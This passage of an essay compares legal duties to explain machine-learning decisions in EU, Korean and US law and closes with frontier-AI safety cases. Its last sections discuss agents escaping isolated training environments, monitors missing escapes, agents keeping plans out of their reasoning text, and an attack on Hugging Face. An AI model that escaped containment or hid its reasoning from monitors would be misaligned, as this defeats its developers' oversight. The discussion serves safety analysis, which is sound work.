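The Court suggested that the Austrian judges could treat the requirement as met by a statement of how much the result would have changed if the data had been different. The hypothetical bank could give this counterfactual explanation without replacing its neural network.

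The ruling doesn't favour readable models as such. A patient person could check a linear formula with 10,000 terms, but a bank that sent it to an applicant would fail the Court's test. The same bank might pass if it used an unreadable network and gave the applicant a clear counterfactual, though the Court said only that such a statement could be enough. The bank's counterfactual leaves out the 10-point penalty for people with low incomes and high debts, and a judge might well regard that penalty as one of the "principles actually applied".

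Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally let companies withhold trade secrets, but the Court held that such a blanket exclusion conflicts with the GDPR. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The same rule applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores the expert wanted. CK might therefore never be able to check the explanation herself, but someone with full access could check it for her.

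This right applies only to decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly serious effects. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU had already ruled that calculating a score counts as such a decision if another company, such as a phone company, "draws strongly" on the score, as the law firm Arthur Cox summarises it.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

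The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a person makes the final decision. Article 86 covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, education and creditworthiness. If an organisation bases a decision on an AI system's output in one of these uses, and the decision seriously affects someone in a way she considers harmful, she can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

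This right covers more decisions than the GDPR's, since it still applies when a loan officer signs off, but the explanation it provides may be less informative. A bank could explain that the network supplied a risk score, that the score was high and that the officer gave it great weight. That describes the system's role without explaining why the score was high. Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR.

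The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act formally took effect on 2 August 2026, though the date is less clear than it looks. The Act began to apply in general that day, and Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended provision on dates, still gives that date. Shortly beforehand, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Those duties are in Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, points out, and the Omnibus did not postpone it.

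In practice they may have to wait. The provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III, so it's uncertain whether any system legally counts as high-risk yet. The Omnibus also reworded an exemption for older systems. If a high-risk system was already on the market or in service before the Chapter III date, the Act applies to the organisations that supply and use it only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Any system that can refuse someone a loan today was in service before December 2027, so the exemption, read literally, covers it. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring their older systems into line.

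A court could decide otherwise, because the legislators chose which provisions to postpone and did not include Article 86. Until one does, someone a bank turns down in late 2026 has a much stronger case under the GDPR, if the decision was automated.

### South Korea's limit of technical feasibility

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that may seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields, including health care, hiring and loan screening. Article 34 requires companies that provide such AI to make and carry out a plan for explaining the system's final result, the main criteria behind it and, in outline, the training data.

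The duty applies only as far as is technically feasible. Under Article 3, which states the Act's general principles, people affected by AI should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind a result, again only as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. The Korean text comes close to allowing the excuse of complexity, which the CJEU rejected. If nobody knows how to explain a system's results, the company has less to explain and may keep using the system.

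How much this weakens the duty depends on the model and on whether the alternatives to it count. If a network scores loan applications, the company can almost always run it again with a higher income, so at least a counterfactual explanation is technically feasible. Much less is currently possible for a language model that reads a whole file and writes an assessment. A stricter reader could ask whether an explanation would have been feasible with another model. If a readable model predicts defaults nearly as well, the bank made its decisions hard to explain by choosing the network. The wording doesn't clearly require that comparison, and a company would prefer the more lenient reading.

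Enforcement is also mild. The science ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a violation, and a company that ignores the order risks a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The ministry said it would not impose fines for at least the first year, which includes all of 2026.

### Medical software that a doctor can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must work with medical information such as test results and patient records, and must not analyse scans or other medical images or signals. It must also be intended to let professionals review the basis of each recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when treating a patient.

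The FDA revised its guidance on this exception in January 2026. It now tolerates software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided that the software meets the other conditions. Previously, the FDA expected a list of options. The doctor must still be able to review the basis for the recommendation, because the statute requires it. The FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it came from and how well it did in clinical tests. It also recommends that the software show the doctor which facts about the patient it used and which were missing. Software for urgent decisions is unlikely to qualify because the doctor doesn't have time to review the basis.

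Doctors could read MYCIN's rules, so it might qualify today if meningitis didn't need such urgent treatment. The neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia would have more difficulty qualifying, because no doctor could review how it weighted the facts.

Software that fails the condition can still be sold, but it counts as a device, and its maker usually has to show the FDA that it is safe and effective. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices has more than a thousand entries. Most are for reading medical images, where explaining the output would not have spared the software FDA review. A maker of advisory software can either let doctors check the reasons for its advice or have the FDA review its results. This fits London's argument that careful testing can replace explanation in medicine.

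Both routes have a weakness. The pneumonia network would have scored better on old records by following the false asthma rule, though a doctor who saw the rule would have objected at once. The exception depends on whether the doctor can review the *basis* of a recommendation, which might be a justification rather than the cause. A language model could recommend a drug for one reason and cite a respectable guideline that gives another. The doctor could still check that the guideline fits her patient, and that may be all she needs. But Bansal's experiments suggest that the explanation would also make her more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

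### Whether the duties changed the models

American lenders have had to give reasons for adverse credit decisions for about half a century, so if explanation duties drove opaque models out of lending, the effect should be visible there. Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022), a law firm's note to clients, describes black-box models and complex algorithms as widely used for credit decisions, and adds that lenders and developers may not fully understand the reasons for some outputs. The note gives no figures, so it shows at most that the duty hadn't kept such models out of lending.

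The duty seems to have influenced how some companies build their models. Equifax, one of the largest American credit bureaus, patented a neural network for credit scoring that is constrained during training so that each factor can push the score in only one direction. More missed payments, for instance, can never improve a score. This constraint rules out models like the hypothetical model B, whose score first fell and then rose with income. Equifax advertises the network as a way to use machine learning and still produce the reasons that lenders must give.

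That is one company's account of its own product. The constraint may also have appealed to Equifax because it makes a score easier to defend to customers. To measure the effect of the duty, researchers would need to compare similar lenders with and without it, or the same lenders before and after it began. Good evidence of that kind is missing for all five jurisdictions and uses. The Korean duty and the new EU right are too recent to have produced much evidence. The French bar covers only public agencies, few of which would let a self-revising model decide cases alone even without the bar.

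### Banning, conditioning and informing

| Rule | What must be explained, and to whom | If nobody can explain the system | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit refusals | The specific principal reasons, to the applicant | The lender breaks the law if it uses the system to refuse people | In force; the 2022 guidance on complex algorithms is withdrawn |
| French decisions by algorithm alone | How the system handled the case, in detail, to the person concerned | The agency can't use it as the sole basis of a decision | In force |
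| EU automated decisions | The procedure and principles actually applied, to the person concerned | The company breaches the GDPR, however complex the system is | In force; Article 86 adds a right that may have little effect before December 2027 |
| South Korean high-impact AI | The result, the main criteria and an outline of the training data, under the company's own plan | The duty shrinks to what is technically feasible | In force since January 2026, with fines on hold |
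| US software that advises clinicians | The basis of each recommendation, to the clinician | The FDA regulates it as a device | In force; the FDA revised its guidance in January 2026 |

Only the French ruling bans a type of system for a particular use. If a model revises its own rules without approval, an agency can't use it for that purpose, even if the agency shows that the model is accurate or that the applicant was treated correctly. The ban is tolerable because it is narrow, and an agency can comply by approving each change.

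The American credit rule and the GDPR let a lender use any kind of model, as long as the lender can give each person the explanation the law requires. The lender must find a suitable method for producing that explanation, so it has an incentive to choose a model for which one exists. The FDA's condition is milder, because a maker that can't meet it loses an exemption rather than the right to sell.

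A duty to inform doesn't restrict which model an organisation can use. The Korean Act mostly imposes this kind of duty, and so does Article 86, at least where an organisation can comply by describing what part the system played. Such a duty has little effect on performance, since a company can keep its best model and report what it knows. But a company that knows very little about its model can't tell the person who asks much.

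The difference is clearest for a bank whose network retrains every night. The French ruling wouldn't apply, because a bank isn't a public agency. Under the American rule and the GDPR, the bank would have to explain why the version of the network that refused an applicant did so. If she asked three weeks later, the bank would need to have saved that version or worked out the reasons at the time. Under a mere duty to inform, it might be enough to tell her that the system learns continually from new data.

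## When an explanation should be required, and what it preserves

Lenders and public agencies must give explanations only for particular uses of machine learning, so society risks losing the gains only in those uses. This weakens the opacity argument's conclusion that society must lose either command of its machines or the gains from them.

Explanation and performance can still conflict within a single use, when people have a strong claim to reasons and only an opaque model does the job well. Requiring explanations only for certain uses also doesn't help much with the largest language models, because developers train them before anyone knows what people will use them for. Which uses should require an explanation depends on what people would lose without one.

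### What an explanation can preserve

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people rarely want an explanation of a model for its own sake. They want to know whether its outputs are justified or whether it discriminates, and there may be other ways to find out. Anyone who proposes an explainability requirement should therefore name its purpose and show that testing, proof or an audit wouldn't serve that purpose as well. The usual purposes are to let people contest decisions, discover errors, assign responsibility, correct the system and maintain human knowledge of the field.

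Norvig would look for unfairness in a model's decisions over time. This works well for detecting unfairness to a group, but it may not help one person contest her own refusal. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant after entering another customer's debt in her file. An audit of 100,000 decisions won't reveal the error, because one mistake barely changes the averages. If the bank gives her debts as the main reason for the refusal, she knows to check the debts listed in her file. Krishnan could reply that a copy of the file would be enough, and that is true if the file is short. If it has 400 entries, she also needs to know which ones affected the decision.

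In *AI Makes Decisions We Don’t Understand. That’s a Problem*, Bryan Routledge, a finance professor at Carnegie Mellon University, imagines an applicant who asks why she was denied a loan that a similar person got. The company answers that it keeps adjusting its model. Routledge, who has defended a right to explanation with Tae Wan Kim, doesn't think this would satisfy her. But Rayid Ghani and Zachary Lipton, machine-learning researchers at the same university, point out that explaining one output doesn't show whether the model is biased overall. Audits and explanations catch different faults, and Computerworld reports that Norvig himself thought it good to have both.

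Explanations also help people find errors they didn't know to test for. Ghani imagines a medical model whose predictions depend heavily on the day of the week patients enter hospital. A doctor who learned this would either distrust the model or investigate what happens on that day. In Davey's *Explainable AI* (2017), the computer scientist Dan Weld describes a similar fault. A program that has learned to recognise dogs only from pictures of brown and black ones may be very confident that a white dog isn't a dog. Test pictures from the same collection contain no white dogs either, so they won't expose the mistake, but an explanation that mentioned fur colour would.

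This works only when a person can recognise the fault. Ghani notes that people use predictive models for things they can't predict well themselves, so they often can't tell whether an explanation is correct. Anyone can see that fur colour is a bad reason, but few people could judge a claim that some mix of blood values predicts a relapse without running a trial.

Responsibility depends less on explanations. A law can make a hospital pay for every wrong diagnosis whether or not anyone knows why its model failed, and a log can record who approved the model and on what evidence. An explanation helps a court decide whether someone should have known about the fault, which matters more for blame than for compensation. But automatic compensation fails people who can't show that a decision was wrong, such as a borrower who was refused a loan and has no way to prove she would have repaid it.

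To correct a system, engineers can often retrain and retest it, but if they don't know what caused the fault, they may fix only the cases they tested. They need detailed, faithful explanations, and they can spend a day and use special tools to understand them. A one-line notice to an applicant doesn't help engineers much.

Testing and proof substitute least well for explanation when the purpose is human knowledge. A trial can show that a model finds tumours reliably, and Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people learn nothing about tumours or the mathematics from either result. To learn, they need an explanation of the subject, which needn't describe how the model worked. Go players learned from AlphaGo's move 37 by working out its purpose themselves.

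Leventi-Peetz and colleagues ask how anyone could have convinced a person beforehand that AlphaGo's move was the right one. If the rules had required AlphaGo to justify each move before playing it, nobody would have learned anything from this one. They have a point when they warn that discarding what nobody fully understands wastes potential, including knowledge that people would have gained later. But the stakes are higher in medicine, where an unexplained dose of a drug may kill a patient, than in Go, where an unexplained move can lose at most a game.

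### Where to draw the line

These purposes suggest criteria for when to require an explanation. The simplest is how much is at stake. Ghani says he doesn't care whether anyone can explain why he saw a particular ad, because a good ad and a bad one are worth about the same to him.

The need for an explanation also depends on whether people can check the output without knowing the reasons for it. Ghani separates tasks that people do well but slowly, such as labelling pictures, from tasks they do badly, such as predicting which pupils won't finish school on time. People can see the mistake when a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", but they can't tell whether a fourteen-year-old pupil will graduate by looking at her.

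Some people are entitled to an explanation no matter how accurate the system is. If an agency takes away a family's housing benefit, it owes them its reasons, even if the decision was right.

Changing conditions are a reason to require explanations, because a test shows only how a system handles cases like those in the test. Emmert-Streib and colleagues suggest that an AI system may not need an explanation in ordinary language as long as its error on new cases stays acceptable. They compare it to a nuclear power station, which politicians regulate without understanding the physics. The comparison gives their view limited support, because politicians can rely on physicists who understand reactors, whereas no specialist understands a large neural network that well. Leventi-Peetz and colleagues similarly ask whether a guarantee of very low error could replace explanations. Yet they conclude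 that nobody can safely quantify how well such systems predict under real conditions, so the guarantee would be unavailable where people most need it.

People can correct mistakes after they appear if the harm is reversible, but they need some protection in advance if it isn't. That protection may not have to be an explanation. Weld would have an AI system ask a person for approval before carrying out an unfamiliar plan. This suits a system that works at human speed, but Leventi-Peetz and colleagues object that in a fast-changing system the request may be out of date before a specialist can react.

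Requiring an explanation is usually pointless when the stakes are low or the output is easy to check. When the stakes are high and nobody can check the output, requiring an explanation for the person affected is justified if that person is owed reasons. Shifting conditions and irreversible harm justify requiring one for someone with the skill to act on it, such as an engineer, a doctor or an inspector.

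### When correctable errors beat a lower error rate

An invented example shows how a less accurate model can lead to fewer mistakes. An opaque model gets 8 cases in every 100 wrong, and nobody can contest its decisions. A readable model gets 9 wrong, but its explanations let people discover and correct a share c of those errors. The readable model leaves 9(1 − c) errors, so it does better when

9(1 − c) < 8, which means c > 1/9, or about 11 percent.

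Suppose half of the people harmed by the readable model's mistakes appeal, the explanation exposes the mistake in 40 percent of those appeals, and the bank then reverses its decision in 60 percent of those. The bank would correct 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 12 percent of the mistakes, which is just enough to make the readable model the better choice.

But a bank could also let people appeal the opaque model's decisions, for instance by having an officer review the file afresh. If these appeals correct a share d of the opaque model's errors, the readable model leaves fewer errors uncorrected only if 9(1 − c) < 8(1 − d), which means c > (1 + 8d)/9.

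| Share of the opaque model's errors that appeals correct (d) | Share the readable model must exceed (c) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 30% | 38% |
| 50% | 56% |

The readable model now comes out ahead only if its explanations make appeals more successful. If they add nothing, c equals d and the opaque model stays ahead. A bank can also give counterfactual explanations for an opaque model, which may bring d close to c. The lead c needs over d shrinks as appeals improve, from 11 points in the top row to 6 in the bottom one, because appeals then leave fewer errors uncorrected and the opaque model's greater accuracy brings less benefit.

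Explanations help less in real lending than in the basic formula, because people appeal only against refusals. If 3 of the readable model's 9 errors are wrongful refusals and the other 6 are loans to people who default, the bank has to reverse more than a third of the wrongful refusals to beat an opaque model without appeals. Appeals can also add errors. If applicants who later default win one appeal per 100 cases, appeals must correct more than 2 of the readable model's 9 errors for it to beat the opaque model.

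The example treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. A hospital might accept several false alarms to avoid missing one cancer.

Cynthia Rudin, who wants readable models for high-stakes decisions, would question the one-point gap, since she thinks a careful search often closes it. If both models get 9 cases wrong, the readable one is the better choice if c is larger than d. In 2019 she considered a rule against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. She also described a milder rule, under which an organisation could use an opaque model but would have to report how accurate readable ones were at the same task. The milder rule is easy to defend when the data is a table, because the comparison takes little work and shows how large the gap is.

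### An advertisement, a loan, a diagnosis and a proof

| Use | Stakes | Can people check the output without reasons? | Who has a claim to reasons? | Do conditions shift? | Is harm reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | Usually low | It hardly matters | Usually nobody | Yes | Yes |
| Loan refusal | High for the applicant | No | The applicant | Yes, for example in a recession | Partly |
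| Diagnosis | High | Sometimes, with another test | The patient | Yes, with new patients or equipment | Often not |
| Mathematical proof | Usually low | Yes, if it is formal | Nobody in particular | No | Usually |
| Training a frontier model | Very high | No | Arguably the public | Yes, as the model changes | Perhaps not |

Most advertisements need no explanation. Advertisements for jobs or housing have higher stakes, but an explanation to the individual is still the wrong remedy, because a woman who never sees a job advertisement doesn't know there is anything to contest. Norvig's method is better because an auditor can compare which advertisements thousands of men and women saw.

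A loan refusal meets nearly every criterion for requiring an explanation, but the rule has to specify what kind of explanation. Lipton complains that many explanation methods are uninformative, and that researchers can drastically change a model's explanations with small adjustments that leave its outputs the same. He worries that such methods will lend academic approval to unethical uses. He accepts counterfactuals, such as telling an applicant that the bank would have approved her mortgage if she had made no late payments for 18 months. A regulator can check these. Ghani would also run experiments to test whether an explanation helps the people it is for, and a regulator could reasonably ask lenders for such evidence.

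If no trustworthy explanation is possible, Lipton would sometimes forbid the use of machine learning, for example in screening job applications. A ban is more honest than accepting a made-up reason, but the human recruiters who take over may be just as biased and no better at explaining their decisions.

Bank supervisors have different interests from applicants. In *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which advises financial supervisors, Fernando Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest accepting models with limited explainability if they perform better and banks have suitable safeguards. When such models calculate how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict them to certain kinds of risk or set a minimum for the result. A minimum limits the damage from an error whatever its cause, so it works without an explanation. It protects depositors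 but doesn't help an applicant whom the bank has wrongly refused. A supervisor could therefore accept an opaque model for calculating capital and, without contradiction, still require the bank to give reasons when it refuses applicants.

Whether a diagnosis needs an explanation depends largely on what happens next. If a model marks a scan as suspicious, doctors can usually order a biopsy, which checks the result even if nobody knows how the model reached it. If the model marks the scan as clear, the patient may go home without anyone checking the result. Hospitals should therefore follow up a sample of the clear results, especially after they buy a new scanner. An explanation matters most when a doctor is about to do something irreversible, such as surgery, based only on the model's output.

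Routledge thinks AI should meet the standard of medicine, where doctors explain treatments so that patients can make an informed choice. Doctors can meet that standard even for a drug whose mechanism nobody knows, by explaining its benefits, risks and alternatives. A patient could get the same kind of explanation of a diagnostic model, based on its trial results.

People can accept the conclusion of a formal proof without an explanation, provided somebody has checked that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Without an explanation, they lose only the knowledge of why the theorem holds. A journal whose readers want that knowledge can reasonably decline a proof that nobody understands, but an engineer who needs only the result can use it. The German authors' warning about wasted potential is most convincing here, since people can accept the result now and study the proof later.

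### A safety case before training

Nobody can faithfully explain the outputs of a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time), so requiring such explanations would amount to a ban. But its developer can explain why it believes that training the model is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to give this kind of explanation before they develop or deploy a system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did.

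On 28 September 2026, the day it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

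The training team has to argue that the rewards won't teach misbehaviour, that agents can't leave their isolated environment, and that monitors will notice if they try. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese summary of the guidelines, describes what follows:

- Another member of staff writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it.
- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
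- If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. The company also prepares a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem undermines the case.
- After a serious incident, researchers experiment on the training process to find the cause, and the company publishes what they conclude.

These rules serve several of the purposes of an explanation without requiring anyone to explain individual outputs. The dissent may reveal errors, the senior leader in charge of the run is responsible for the case, and the search for causes helps engineers correct the model. The rules also address some known failures. Before the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI responded to a warning by closing one security hole and approving a restart within three days. Under the new guidelines, it should have paused the affected runs and asked whether its argument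 that the agents were isolated still held.

A safety case can look sound but wrongly assume that its safeguards fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents escape their isolated environment in 1 of every 100 serious attempts, and that a monitor misses 1 in 10 escapes. If the two failures are unrelated, an agent escapes unnoticed in 1 of every 1,000 attempts. But agents skilled enough to escape may also be better at keeping their plans out of their reasoning text. If the monitor misses half of these agents' escapes, the figure is 1 in 200, five times as high. To know which figure applies, the developer needs some understanding of how its agents behave and why.

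The guidelines therefore try to keep the reasoning text informative. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they advise developers to hide the chain of thought from the automated graders that assign rewards, so that training doesn't teach models to omit suspicious reasoning. The newspaper also notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company.

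On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the link to explanation more direct in *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could rise as safeguards improve. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that it can still monitor its models, so the proposal is in effect an explainability requirement that accepts monitoring in place of a full explanation. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports their warning that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. That comes close to premise 4, which is false as a general claim but more plausible for systems like these.

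An agreed threshold would need a measure of capability that different companies can share. OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, adds that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within an agreed perplexity threshold while its models became much more capable in other ways. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because OpenAI calculated them with its own internal code.

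So far the main burden is delay. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and that its new requirements slow the release of models. A delay of some weeks is a much smaller burden than the hundredfold increase in computing that sparse models need. The burden could grow if a developer found that it couldn't monitor its most capable design, because it would then have to choose another design or wait for better monitoring.

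In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the September proposal would be enough but thinks it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out. The proposal's main weakness is that OpenAI writes the case, reviews it and decides whether to go ahead. Hugging Face had no say in the tests that led to the attack on it, and internal dissent wouldn't have given it one.

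Outside assessors can supply part of what is missing. Mowshowitz quotes the claims that Apollo Research will examine at OpenAI over four months: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A safety case rests on claims like these. Apollo will publish its conclusions, but it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI hasn't announced that any assessor can veto a training run, and its November proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.
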